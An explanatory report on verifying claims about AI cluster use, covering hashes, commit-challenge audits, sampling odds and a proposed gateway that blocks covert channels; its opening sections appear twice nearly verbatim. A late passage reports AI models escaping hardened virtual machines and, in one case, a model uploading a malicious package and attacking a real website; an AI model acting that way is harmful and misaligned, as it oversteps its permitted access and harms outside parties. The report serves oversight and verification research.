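# Verifiable claims about training and inference in isolated compute clusters

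## What is to be verified, and why is it hard?

Compute verification is the checking of claims about what an AI cluster has done. A cluster is a group of specialised chips, often many thousands, connected so that they can train an AI model or run a finished one for users. The operator can find out which model answered which request and what data went into which training run, but everyone else has to rely on what the operator tells them. Research on compute verification looks for ways to give outsiders evidence without forcing the operator to hand over the models, code and customer data that it has good reason to keep secret. Most of the complete designs date from 2025 and 2026 and have not been built.

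In terms borrowed from cryptography, the prover runs the cluster and makes claims about its use, and the verifier is the outside party that checks those claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party.

Suppose a developer claims that at noon on 3 March its model A received a certain request and returned a certain answer. A request and its answer make up an inference exchange. To believe the claim, an outsider needs to know three things. First, the request and answer are the real ones, not a pair written afterwards. Second, the chips were running the weights of model A (the billions of numbers that make up the model), not those of a cheaper model or one that no regulator had approved. Third, those weights produce that answer when given that request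 and the declared settings.

Or suppose the developer claims that step 41,200 of a training run, a single update to the model's weights, started from the weights left by step 41,199, applied one batch of text from a declared dataset, and produced new weights. To accept this claim, the outsider has to believe that the developer used the stated starting weights, batch and update rule. Even if the step is honest, it is little evidence about the whole run. Its starting weights came from the previous step, so each claim depends on the one before it, back to the random numbers with which the run began.

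Both of these are claims that something happened. The developer may also want to claim that nothing else happened, for instance that the cluster served model A all month and trained nothing. Even a perfect record of an exchange or a training step can't establish that.

### Four questions

Baker and colleagues took a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections, modified it, and arrived at four questions that a verifier has to settle:

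1. Accuracy: did the prover really do what it declared?
2. Compliance: if the declaration is true, does the declared use obey the rules? A prover might openly declare a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody notices.
3. Completeness: did the declared cluster do anything that the prover left out?
4. Hidden clusters: does the prover have other clusters that it never declared?

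If the verifier gets satisfactory answers to all four questions, the prover has made no large-scale use of AI chips that breaks the rules. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so smaller uses can go undetected. A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the verifier is worst at answering, and Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that small violations in several areas could combine into a large one.

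Devices on a cluster's cables can help with accuracy and completeness. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose such a device. They leave compliance to a later stage of checking and exclude undeclared clusters from their scope. Equipment in one building can't detect what is going on in another, so a verifier needs other means to deal with undeclared clusters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres.

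Verifying compliance poses a separate problem that engineering in the data centre cannot solve. Even if a verifier proves that a model scored below a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, the test may not measure the danger. Baker and colleagues treat this problem as unsolved.

### How a cluster is laid out

The calculations run on accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the huge matrix multiplications AI models consist of. One server holds several accelerators, often eight, with an ordinary processor, memory and network cards. Servers are mounted in racks, and switches connect the racks.

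Internal ("east-west") links connect the machines within the cluster. They carry tensors, which are blocks of numbers that chips exchange partway through a calculation, either because the model is too big for one chip or because many chips are sharing the work of training. External ("north-south") links connect the cluster to the rest of the world. They carry requests and answers, files, and the sessions staff use to administer the machines.

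In the layout that Cankaya and colleagues describe, a customer's encrypted request passes through a router at the edge of the data centre to a machine that decrypts it. The request then travels in readable form to the server that will answer it, and the answer returns by the same route. Cankaya explains why a verifier would start with the outside links in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a single-author working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Internal links carry far more data and tolerate very little delay, and the tensors they carry, unlike requests in plain English, can't be understood without the rest of the calculation.

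An isolated cluster is one whose only permitted links to the outside run through a monitored device, the gateway. A cluster that serves millions of customers can count as isolated, as long as every cable out of it passes through the gateway and data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio, a forgotten maintenance port or a technician's memory stick. The prover and the verifier would negotiate how many servers stand behind one gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume isolation rather than try to provide it, and they acknowledge that their whole architecture depends on the gateway being the only way out.

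The capacity of a cluster's outside link is sometimes evidence of what the cluster can be used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could answer text requests, which take little bandwidth. It could not usefully join a training run spread over many sites, because the chips in such a run must keep exchanging gradients (the corrections to the weights), which are very large. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that would sit beside AI chips, suggests that an operator who can show that its chips form only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside might avoid more detailed checks.

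### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing the file and checking whether the hashes match.

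This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. If the prover hands over the hash today and the verifier asks for the record next year, only the original will match. But if the record is short or predictable, the verifier can discover it by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Provers usually prevent this by adding a random number to the record before hashing it.

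A busy cluster produces millions of records, and a Merkle tree condenses the commitments to all of them into one. The prover hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that a record is among a million under that root, the prover supplies the record and 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree (2^20 is slightly more than a million). The verifier uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the original. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the prover doesn't have to show the contents of any other record.

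A digital signature ties a message to a private key. The key's holder computes the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if someone has altered the message. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about what it is, what software it loaded or what it observed. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, issue attestations. The signature shows which key signed the statement, but not whether the statement is true, and anyone who obtains the private key can sign any statement with it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that attests to its own location, where anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be anywhere.

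Hashes have a similar limit. A prover can commit to an invented exchange as easily as to a real one, and the hash will still match when the verifier checks it, so somebody has to look at the records themselves.

### Commit, challenge, check

Cankaya's draft follows one request through the whole procedure. The first step is the commitment, in which a tap on the outside link hashes all passing traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends the hashes to both parties. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else. It then keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that identifies what each stretch of hashes stands for, such as a request or the answer to it. The verifier holds only the hashes. Because the tap makes them, the prover can't choose which traffic to commit to.

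Perhaps a day or a year later, the verifier issues a challenge by picking some of the stored hashes at random and demanding the corresponding records. The prover must be bound to every record before it learns which ones the verifier will pick.

The prover feeds the challenged records into an auditing environment, a sealed facility from which only a verdict can leave. Each party has its own trusted computer inside. Both computers hash the records and compare the hashes with the commitments. They then replay the exchange by running the declared model on the recorded request and checking whether it produces the recorded answer. Finally, they screen their findings against the rules, compare verdicts, and release a result only if the verdicts match.

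Cankaya treats different kinds of failure differently. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model or its settings, but a technical fault is also possible, so the parties have to investigate. If the two computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the facility and the disagreement has to be investigated. Old records stay open to challenge for as long as the prover must keep them, so a prover who cheats has to get past future checking software as well as today's.

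The same cycle can apply to a training step, where the record consists of the batch and the weights before and after the step. But hardly any of this data normally crosses an outside link during training, so the commitments would have to come from inside the cluster.

### What random checks can catch

Replaying everything would take about as much computing as the cluster did in the first place. The verifier therefore samples. Let p be the share of records that are false and n the number of records that the verifier draws at random. One draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. So

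P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which one record in every thousand is false and a verifier checks 3,200 of them. The chance of finding no false records is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. This calculation does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well on ten billion records as on ten million. This is why sampling looks practical for very large clusters.

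Sampling is much less effective when only one of a million records is false. Then p is 0.000001, and 3,200 checks find the false record with a probability of about 0.3%. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would need to check 950,000 of the million records. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how many false records a violation needs. Running a forbidden service for months, or secretly training a large model and disguising the work as something else, requires thousands of false records, while getting the answer to one dangerous question requires only one.

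The formula also holds only if checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the 96% in the example drops to 80%. Also, p counts only false records that are in the log. Sampling the log cannot reveal traffic that was never recorded there, so it is of little use unless the cluster is really isolated.

Cankaya argues that a detection rate below 100% can still deter cheating. The argument relies on the idea of a covert adversary, from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Cankaya's condition for deterrence is that the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. With a 96% chance of detection, the loss need only be slightly larger than the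 gain, but with a 0.3% chance it has to be more than 300 times as large.

The verifier's chance of catching a cheating prover grows over time, however. If the prover includes one false record among a million each day and the verifier checks 3,200 records a day, the chance of catching the false record on any given day is only about 0.3%. Over a year, the chance of catching at least one is about 69%. A covert attacker has to succeed every time, whereas an open one can fail and try again. This is why Cankaya thinks that even a hostile state would be far cheaper to defend against if it wants to stay hidden.

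I find this persuasive only for provers who have something to lose.

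## What is to be verified, and why is it hard?

Compute verification means checking claims about what an AI cluster has done. A cluster is a group of specialised chips, often many thousands, wired together to train an AI model or run a finished one for users. The operator of a cluster can find out which model answered which request and what data went into which training run, but everyone else has to trust what the operator tells them. Researchers are looking for ways to give others evidence for these claims without forcing the operator to hand over models, code and customer data that it has good reason to keep secret. Most of the complete designs date from 2025 and 2026 and have not been built.

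The field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover runs the cluster and makes claims about its use, and the verifier is the outside party that checks those claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or some third party.

Suppose a developer claims that at noon on 3 March its model A received a certain request and returned a certain answer. A request and its answer make up an inference exchange. To believe the claim, an outsider needs to know three things. The first is that this is the real request and the real answer, rather than a pair made up or altered afterwards. The second is that the chips were running model A's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), rather than those of a cheaper model or one that no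 regulator had approved. The third is that those weights produce that answer when given that request and the declared settings.

Suppose the developer claims that one training step, a single update of the model's weights, started from the weights left by step 41,199, applied one batch of text from a declared dataset, and produced the weights for step 41,200. To accept this claim, the outsider has to believe what the developer says about the starting weights, the batch and the update rule. Even if the claim is true, it is very little evidence about the whole run, because the starting weights came from earlier steps. Each step's claim depends on the one before it, back to the random numbers with which the run began.

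Both of these are claims that something happened. The developer may also want to claim that nothing else happened, for instance that the cluster served model A all month and trained nothing. No record of an exchange or a step, however good, can establish that.

### Four questions

Baker and colleagues took a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections, modified it, and arrived at four questions that a verifier has to settle:

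1. Accuracy: did the prover really do what it declared?
2. Compliance: if the declaration is true, does the declared use obey the rules? A prover might openly declare a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody notices.
3. Completeness: did the declared cluster do anything that the prover left out?
4. Hidden clusters: does the prover have other clusters that it never declared?

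If the verifier can answer all four questions well, the prover has not used AI chips on a large scale against the rules. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so smaller uses can go undetected. A prover who wants to cheat will target the question the verifier answers worst, and Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that small violations under several headings could combine into a large one.

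Devices on a cluster's cables can help with accuracy and completeness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a device and leaves compliance to a later stage of checking. It excludes undeclared clusters from its scope because equipment in one building can't detect what is happening in another. A verifier needs other means to find those clusters, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking AI chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres.

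Compliance is also hard to verify because a test of dangerous abilities may not measure the danger. This problem remains even if a verifier can establish beyond doubt that a model scored below some threshold on the test. Engineering in the data centre cannot solve it, and Baker and colleagues treat it as unsolved.

### How a cluster is laid out

The calculations run on accelerators, which are chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the huge matrix multiplications that make up AI models. Each server holds several accelerators, often eight, with an ordinary processor, memory and network cards. Racks hold stacks of servers, and switches connect the racks.

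Internal links, which engineers call "east-west" links, connect the cluster's machines to each other. They carry tensors, which are blocks of numbers from partway through a calculation. Chips have to pass these to each other when a model is too big for one chip or when many chips share the work of training. External, or "north-south", links connect the cluster to the outside world. They carry requests and answers, files, and the sessions in which staff administer the machines.

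In Cankaya and colleagues' layout, a customer's request arrives encrypted and passes through a router at the edge of the data centre to a machine that decrypts it. The request then travels in readable form to the server that will answer it, and the answer returns by the same route. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya alone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a verifier would start with the outside links. Internal links carry far more data and tolerate very little delay, and a tensor can't be interpreted without the rest of the calculation, whereas a request in plain English can be understood on its own.

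An isolated cluster is one whose only permitted links to the outside run through a monitored device, the gateway. It can still be online and serve millions of customers, as long as every cable out of it passes through the gateway and there is no other route, such as a hidden radio, a forgotten maintenance port or a technician with a memory stick. The prover and the verifier would negotiate how many servers stand behind one gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume isolation rather than trying to provide it, and acknowledge that their whole architecture depends on the gateway being the only way out.

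The capacity of a cluster's link to the outside is sometimes evidence of what the cluster can be used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could answer text requests, because text takes little bandwidth, but it could not usefully join a training run spread over many sites, because the chips in such a run must keep exchanging gradients (the corrections to the weights), which are very large. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that would work alongside AI chips, suggests that an operator who can show that its chips form only small clusters with little outside bandwidth might escape more detailed checks.

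### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a one-comma change produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing the file and checking whether the hashes match.

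This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. The prover gives the verifier the hash now, and if the verifier later asks for the record, only the original will match. If the record is short or predictable, though, the verifier can discover it by hashing every likely guess. Provers usually prevent this by adding a random number to the record before hashing it.

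A busy cluster produces millions of records, and a Merkle tree condenses the commitments to all of them into one. The prover hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, the root. To show that a record is one of a million under that root, the prover supplies the record and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree (2^20 is slightly more than a million). The verifier uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the original. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and the prover does not show the contents of the other records.

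The holder of a private key computes a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key signed the message and that no one has altered the message since. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about what it is, what software it loaded or what it observed. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, issue such attestations. A valid signature shows only which key signed the statement, so the statement may still be false, and anyone who obtains the key can sign anything with it. For example, Scher and Thiergart note that if a chip attests to its own location, anyone who extracts its key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

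Hashes have a similar limit. A prover can commit to an invented exchange as easily as to a real one, and the hash will still match when the verifier checks it, so someone has to examine the records.

### Commit, challenge, check

Cankaya's draft follows one request through the whole procedure, which begins with a commitment. A tap on the outside link hashes all passing traffic, one group of packets at a time, without interpreting it, and sends the hashes to both parties. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap has sent the verifier only hashes. It then keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of hashes represents, such as a request or the answer to it. The verifier holds only the hashes. Because the tap makes them, the prover can't choose which traffic to commit to.

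Perhaps a day later, perhaps a year, the verifier issues a challenge by picking some of the stored hashes at random and demanding the records behind them. The commitments must bind the prover to every record before the prover learns which ones the verifier will pick.

The prover feeds the challenged records into an auditing environment, a sealed facility where each party has its own trusted computer. Both computers hash the records and compare the results with the commitments. They then replay the exchange by running the declared model on the recorded request and checking whether it produces the recorded answer. Finally, they check their findings against the rules and compare verdicts, and only a verdict they agree on leaves the facility.

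Cankaya treats different kinds of failure differently. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the two computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the facility and the disagreement has to be investigated. Old records stay open to challenge for as long as the prover must keep them, so a cheating prover has to fool future checking software as well as today's.

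The same cycle can also be used for a training step, where the record is the weights before the step, the batch, and the weights after the step. But hardly any of this data normally crosses the cluster's external links during training, so the commitments would have to come from inside the cluster.

### What random checks can catch

Replaying everything would take a great deal of computing, so the verifier samples. Let p be the share of records that are false and n the number of records that the verifier draws at random. One draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. So

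P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 3,200 checks and one false record in every thousand. The chance of finding no false records is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for ten billion records as for ten million, which is why sampling looks practical for very large clusters.

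A verifier is much less likely to find a single false record among a million. In that case p is 0.000001, and 3,200 checks find the record with a probability of about 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would need to check 950,000 records. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how many false records a violation needs. Someone who runs a forbidden service for months and disguises it as something else has to falsify thousands of records, while someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question has to falsify only one.

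The formula also assumes that a check detects every false record it is applied to. If it detects only half of them, the 96% in the example drops to 80%. And p covers only false records in the log. Sampling the log cannot reveal traffic that was never recorded, so sampling is of little use unless the cluster is really isolated.

Cankaya argues that a detection rate below 100% can still deter cheating. The argument relies on the idea of a covert adversary, from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection. By Cankaya's condition, cheating is deterred when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. With a 96% chance of detection, the loss need only be slightly larger than the gain, but with a 0.3% chance it has to be more than 300 times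 as large.

However, the verifier becomes more likely to catch repeated cheating over time. Suppose a prover slips one false record into each day's million, and the verifier checks 3,200 of each day's records. The chance of catching the false record on any given day is only 0.32%, but the chance of catching at least one over a year is about 69%. Cankaya thinks a covert adversary is far cheaper to defend against than an open one, even when it is a state, because it has to stay hidden every time, while an open attacker can fail and try again.

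The argument applies only to provers with something to lose. A government that has already decided to leave an agreement is not a covert adversary, and neither is a company that can easily afford the fine. Cankaya also concedes that a state could secretly test its attacks on a replica of the equipment and use only those that worked reliably.

False alarms are probably the more awkward problem. The verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If one in 10,000 honest records fails its check, about 27% of audits with 3,200 checks would raise at least one alarm against an honest prover. Dismissing such alarms would give a cheating prover a ready excuse, but if the verifier treats each one as a breach, the agreement will not last long. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the ordinary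 fault rate beforehand and to agree on steps of increasingly close investigation that end in a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify those steps.

### Who wants the checks, and what they have now

Rival states have the strongest reason to want verifiable claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare their position to the prisoner's dilemma, because each side might prefer a deal to a race but neither will hold back if it can't see whether the other is doing the same. They note that new ways of verifying missiles made more arms-control deals politically possible at the end of the Cold War. States are also the hardest to satisfy, because each suspects that the other will use inspections to steal secrets. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious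 effort. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research, though they note that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

A domestic regulator could use many of the same mechanisms on companies, for example to check that a developer tested a model before releasing it widely. A customer has a narrower interest in checking that the model answering their queries is the one they are paying for. The same question comes up between countries. Baker and colleagues list, as one possible rule, a promise to share access to a particular model with other states, which would then need to know that they were getting that model.

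For now, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the containment of its most advanced models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now work with a stored version of the web, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the change followed a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* is fairly candid about what its strongest models found when it set them to attack the new boundaries, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be separate. But readers of the announcement cannot check that a given training run took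 place offline.

Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations in the same month, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). The incidents behind that decision show that a statement about isolation can be false without anyone lying. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that an outside partner had built evaluations meant to run the model, Claude, in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. One version of Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. A gateway on the outside link would have recorded that traffic, whatever anyone believed about the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that a search of transcripts from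 the company's recent internal evaluations found further misconfigurations that models had used, but no harm to outside systems.

Anthropic has gone further than an announcement by signing an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period in question, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. Investigators who can question staff may well learn things that a hash could not reveal. But the prover still grants the access, and its own systems made the records. If a transcript were missing from the logs, METR would need some other record, one that Anthropic could not have edited, to notice the gap.

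## How does a gateway record what enters and leaves a cluster?

A verifier needs a device that the prover does not control to get a record that the prover could not have edited. Cankaya and colleagues presented one detailed design, the Secure Gateway Device, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The device would sit on the links between a cluster and the outside world, hash everything that passes, and send only the hashes to the verifier. Nobody has built one yet, though most of its parts exist.

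Copying the traffic is fairly easy, but the gateway's design is complicated because the prover and the verifier distrust each other and both have to accept it. The prover could get the results of secret work out of the cluster by hiding messages in parts of the traffic that audits don't cover. The verifier could build the device so that it leaks model weights or customer data along with the hashes.

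### One packet's journey

Networks divide data into packets. A packet's payload is the piece of data it carries, such as part of a customer's request. The packet's headers hold addresses, port numbers, sequence numbers and other information used to deliver it.

Cankaya and colleagues place the gateway just behind the machine in the data centre that decrypts incoming requests. However, Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, that providers typically decrypt customer traffic at sites closer to the customer, so it often reaches the data centre in readable form. The gateway works with either arrangement, as long as it comes after the decryption.

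The gateway then rewrites the packet's headers, because a sender can use the header fields whose values it chooses to send a signal that an audit of payloads would not find. These fields include the port number, which a computer picks more or less arbitrarily when it opens a connection, and the random starting value for the sequence numbers that keep the packets in order. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of the port number at about 15 bits per connection. *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) measured 32 bits per connection for the starting sequence number.

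The gateway replaces all such values with its own. Security researchers call such a device an active warden, because it changes the traffic instead of only inspecting it. The changes have to be consistent or the connection breaks, so the gateway keeps a table of them. If it replaces a port number in a request, it has to put the original number back in the reply. If it shifts a starting sequence number, it has to shift the number in every later packet by the same amount, and undo the shift in the acknowledgements that come back. The table takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. Padding only brings short packets up to a minimum length, so the gateway replaces it with zeros.

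The gaps between packets can also carry information, as can small variations in the light in an optical fibre. The gateway therefore holds all packets in a buffer and retransmits them on a fixed schedule. This adds a delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds, which most customers would probably not notice, since a language model needs about 30 milliseconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

A hash processor also takes the payloads from a group of packets and computes one hash for the whole group. It leaves out the headers, partly because operators rarely store them. If the hash covered a random, unsaved header value, the prover could never reproduce the hash. Leaving out the headers also lets the gateway hash a packet before or after rewriting it.

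The packet then continues to the server that answers the request, and the gateway handles the answer the same way on its way out. A large data centre would probably need many gateways, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips, because one device would not have enough memory for the whole site's connection tables.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

In the working draft on low-trust verification, Cankaya advises strongly against relying on a chip that both parties trust. Researchers have made malicious chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, not the circuits or layout, and such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

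Each party in the gateway relies on its own processors and uses passive fibre splitters to watch what the other party's processors send. Manufacturers make the simplest kind of splitter by fusing the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. The splitter has no software or circuits that could hide anything, and both parties can examine it under a microscope.

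The hash processor belongs to the verifier, so the prover has reason to distrust it. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends, which the prover can compare with the hashes it computes itself.

Correct hashes could still carry a message if they were sent slightly early or late. To prevent this, they pass through a second device, controlled by the prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back and sets the times at which the hashes are sent on. Because this device might have changed the hashes, another splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's hash processor, which compares the copy with what it sent.

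If all customer traffic has to pass through a gateway that the verifier supplied, the prover may fear that the gateway will alter it, for instance to corrupt training data. Cankaya's research note proposes putting splitters before and after the gateway so that the prover can compare what went in with what came out.

The random values in the headers need a different solution. A fixed formula would let both parties check the warden easily, but it would also let an attacker predict sequence numbers and hijack connections. If one party supplied the random values, it could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the parties produce the values together, using a coin-flip protocol. Each party's generator generates a number and commits to it. After both have committed, the parties reveal their numbers, and the protocol combines them bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ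 and 0 where they match. For example, if the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101.

The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, because neither party can see the other's number before choosing its own. The parties generate these values in bulk ahead of time so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip, and the warden uses them strictly in order so that it can't pick whichever value suits it. Each party knows which value comes next and can use its splitter to check that the warden wrote the right one.

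If one of these checks finds that the two parties' processors disagree, something has to raise an alarm. Because the alarm is itself a message, a malicious device can leak one bit each time it deliberately produces a fault. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a tolerable rate of faults and investigate if faults exceed it. How to build an alarm channel that a hostile state could not exploit is still an open question.

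### Times, keys and storage

Each party logs when it receives each hash. The splitter delivers both copies at practically the same moment, so the two logs should agree. The gateway does not add timestamps itself because the last digits of a precise timestamp are unpredictable, so nobody could check whether they contained a hidden message. If hashes stop arriving, the verifier will notice the gap. Cankaya suggests that the gateway could sign a running summary of all the hashes so far to stop the prover from dropping individual hashes on the way.

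Some data centres also encrypt traffic between their own machines, all the way to the server that does the work. The gateway then hashes data it can't read, but it still rewrites the headers, which remain readable. The prover keeps the encryption keys with its records and supplies them to the auditing environment if the verifier challenges those records. By then the session is over and the keys are no longer in use. A prover that chose its own keys could hide information in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the coin-flip protocol might supply the keys too.

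If the encryption keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment, the prover can't hand them over, because the environment hides keys from the machine's operator, who in this case is the prover. Cankaya's research note suggests that the parties could either leave the monitored links unencrypted or have the gateway take part in the encryption, which would be more complex and probably slower. The problem is rare in frontier AI clusters today, but Cankaya expects it to become more common as NVIDIA builds more of this protection into its products.

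Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much storage the prover would need for its copy of the traffic from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second. Chat services often send each token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, and a year of such traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes. At early 2026 prices, hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This excludes the machines needed to run the drives. But the estimate uses deliberately wasteful assumptions, and the prover could save a lot of space by storing the tokens and regenerating the wrappers. Internal links carry much heavier traffic. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from a single tap there would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds.

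The amount of storage the verifier needs depends on how many packets share a hash. The same cluster would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year with one hash per packet, or 2 petabytes with one hash per 100 packets. Larger groups take less storage but require more recomputation for each check. With one hash per month, a single check would require recomputing a month of work.

A group of packets can also span more than one answer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the cluster sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover's manifest therefore has to record which parts of which answers each hash covers.

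Larger groups also stop the verifier from guessing what the customers' answers contain. If a hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash each of the 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the match. Longer sequences are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware. In a month it could try 5.2 × 10^20 possibilities, enough to cover every sequence of three tokens. Real text is more predictable than arbitrary sequences, and if only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each position, the chip could cover every plausible sequence of six. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together, which would make guessing impractical.

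### What a matching hash proves

If the verifier challenges a hash and the prover produces a matching record, the verifier knows that exactly these bytes crossed this link at about the time in its log. It does not know what computation produced them, because the hash would be the same if the bytes had come from an unapproved model, a file on a disk or a person at a keyboard. The replay checks what computation produced the bytes, but not whether the rules allowed it.

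Some traffic can't be replayed. For example, a server may report its temperature or fan speed, which no one can recompute afterwards. The gateway does not alter these figures, because they are part of the payload. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to the agreement to limit how much of this uncheckable data may exit the cluster, which is easy to enforce because the hashes cover the data.

Cankaya and colleagues also make the stronger claim that if the verifier checks enough records and they all match, it can become confident that the cluster ran no hidden workloads, because the cluster would not have had the time or spare capacity to run them. This follows only if the declared work uses all of the cluster's capacity. If it uses 70% of a 200,000-GPU cluster, the equivalent of 60,000 GPUs is free for other work, and every hash may still match. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that a tap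 on the outside links does not directly prevent hidden work, only the export of its results.

A gateway that records only what enters and leaves a cluster can miss hidden work, because some of that work does not need to export anything for a long time. If a prover secretly trains a model, the weights can stay on the cluster's own disks. Every byte that leaves has an innocent explanation, so the verifier sees nothing wrong. The prover can then wait until the agreement ends and use the model openly. In other cases the result is so small that almost any leak would be enough, for example when the prover only wants to know which of two designs works better. The prover can also get instructions in fairly easily. The gateway hashes incoming requests and files but does not limit what someone can hide in them, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to future work.

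The gateway is most useful against a prover who needs a steady flow of results, such as a company that secretly sells access to a forbidden model. It is much less useful against a state that is willing to wait for results. To detect hidden work by such a state, the verifier needs evidence from inside the cluster, such as measurements of how busy the chips are.

### What can still get out

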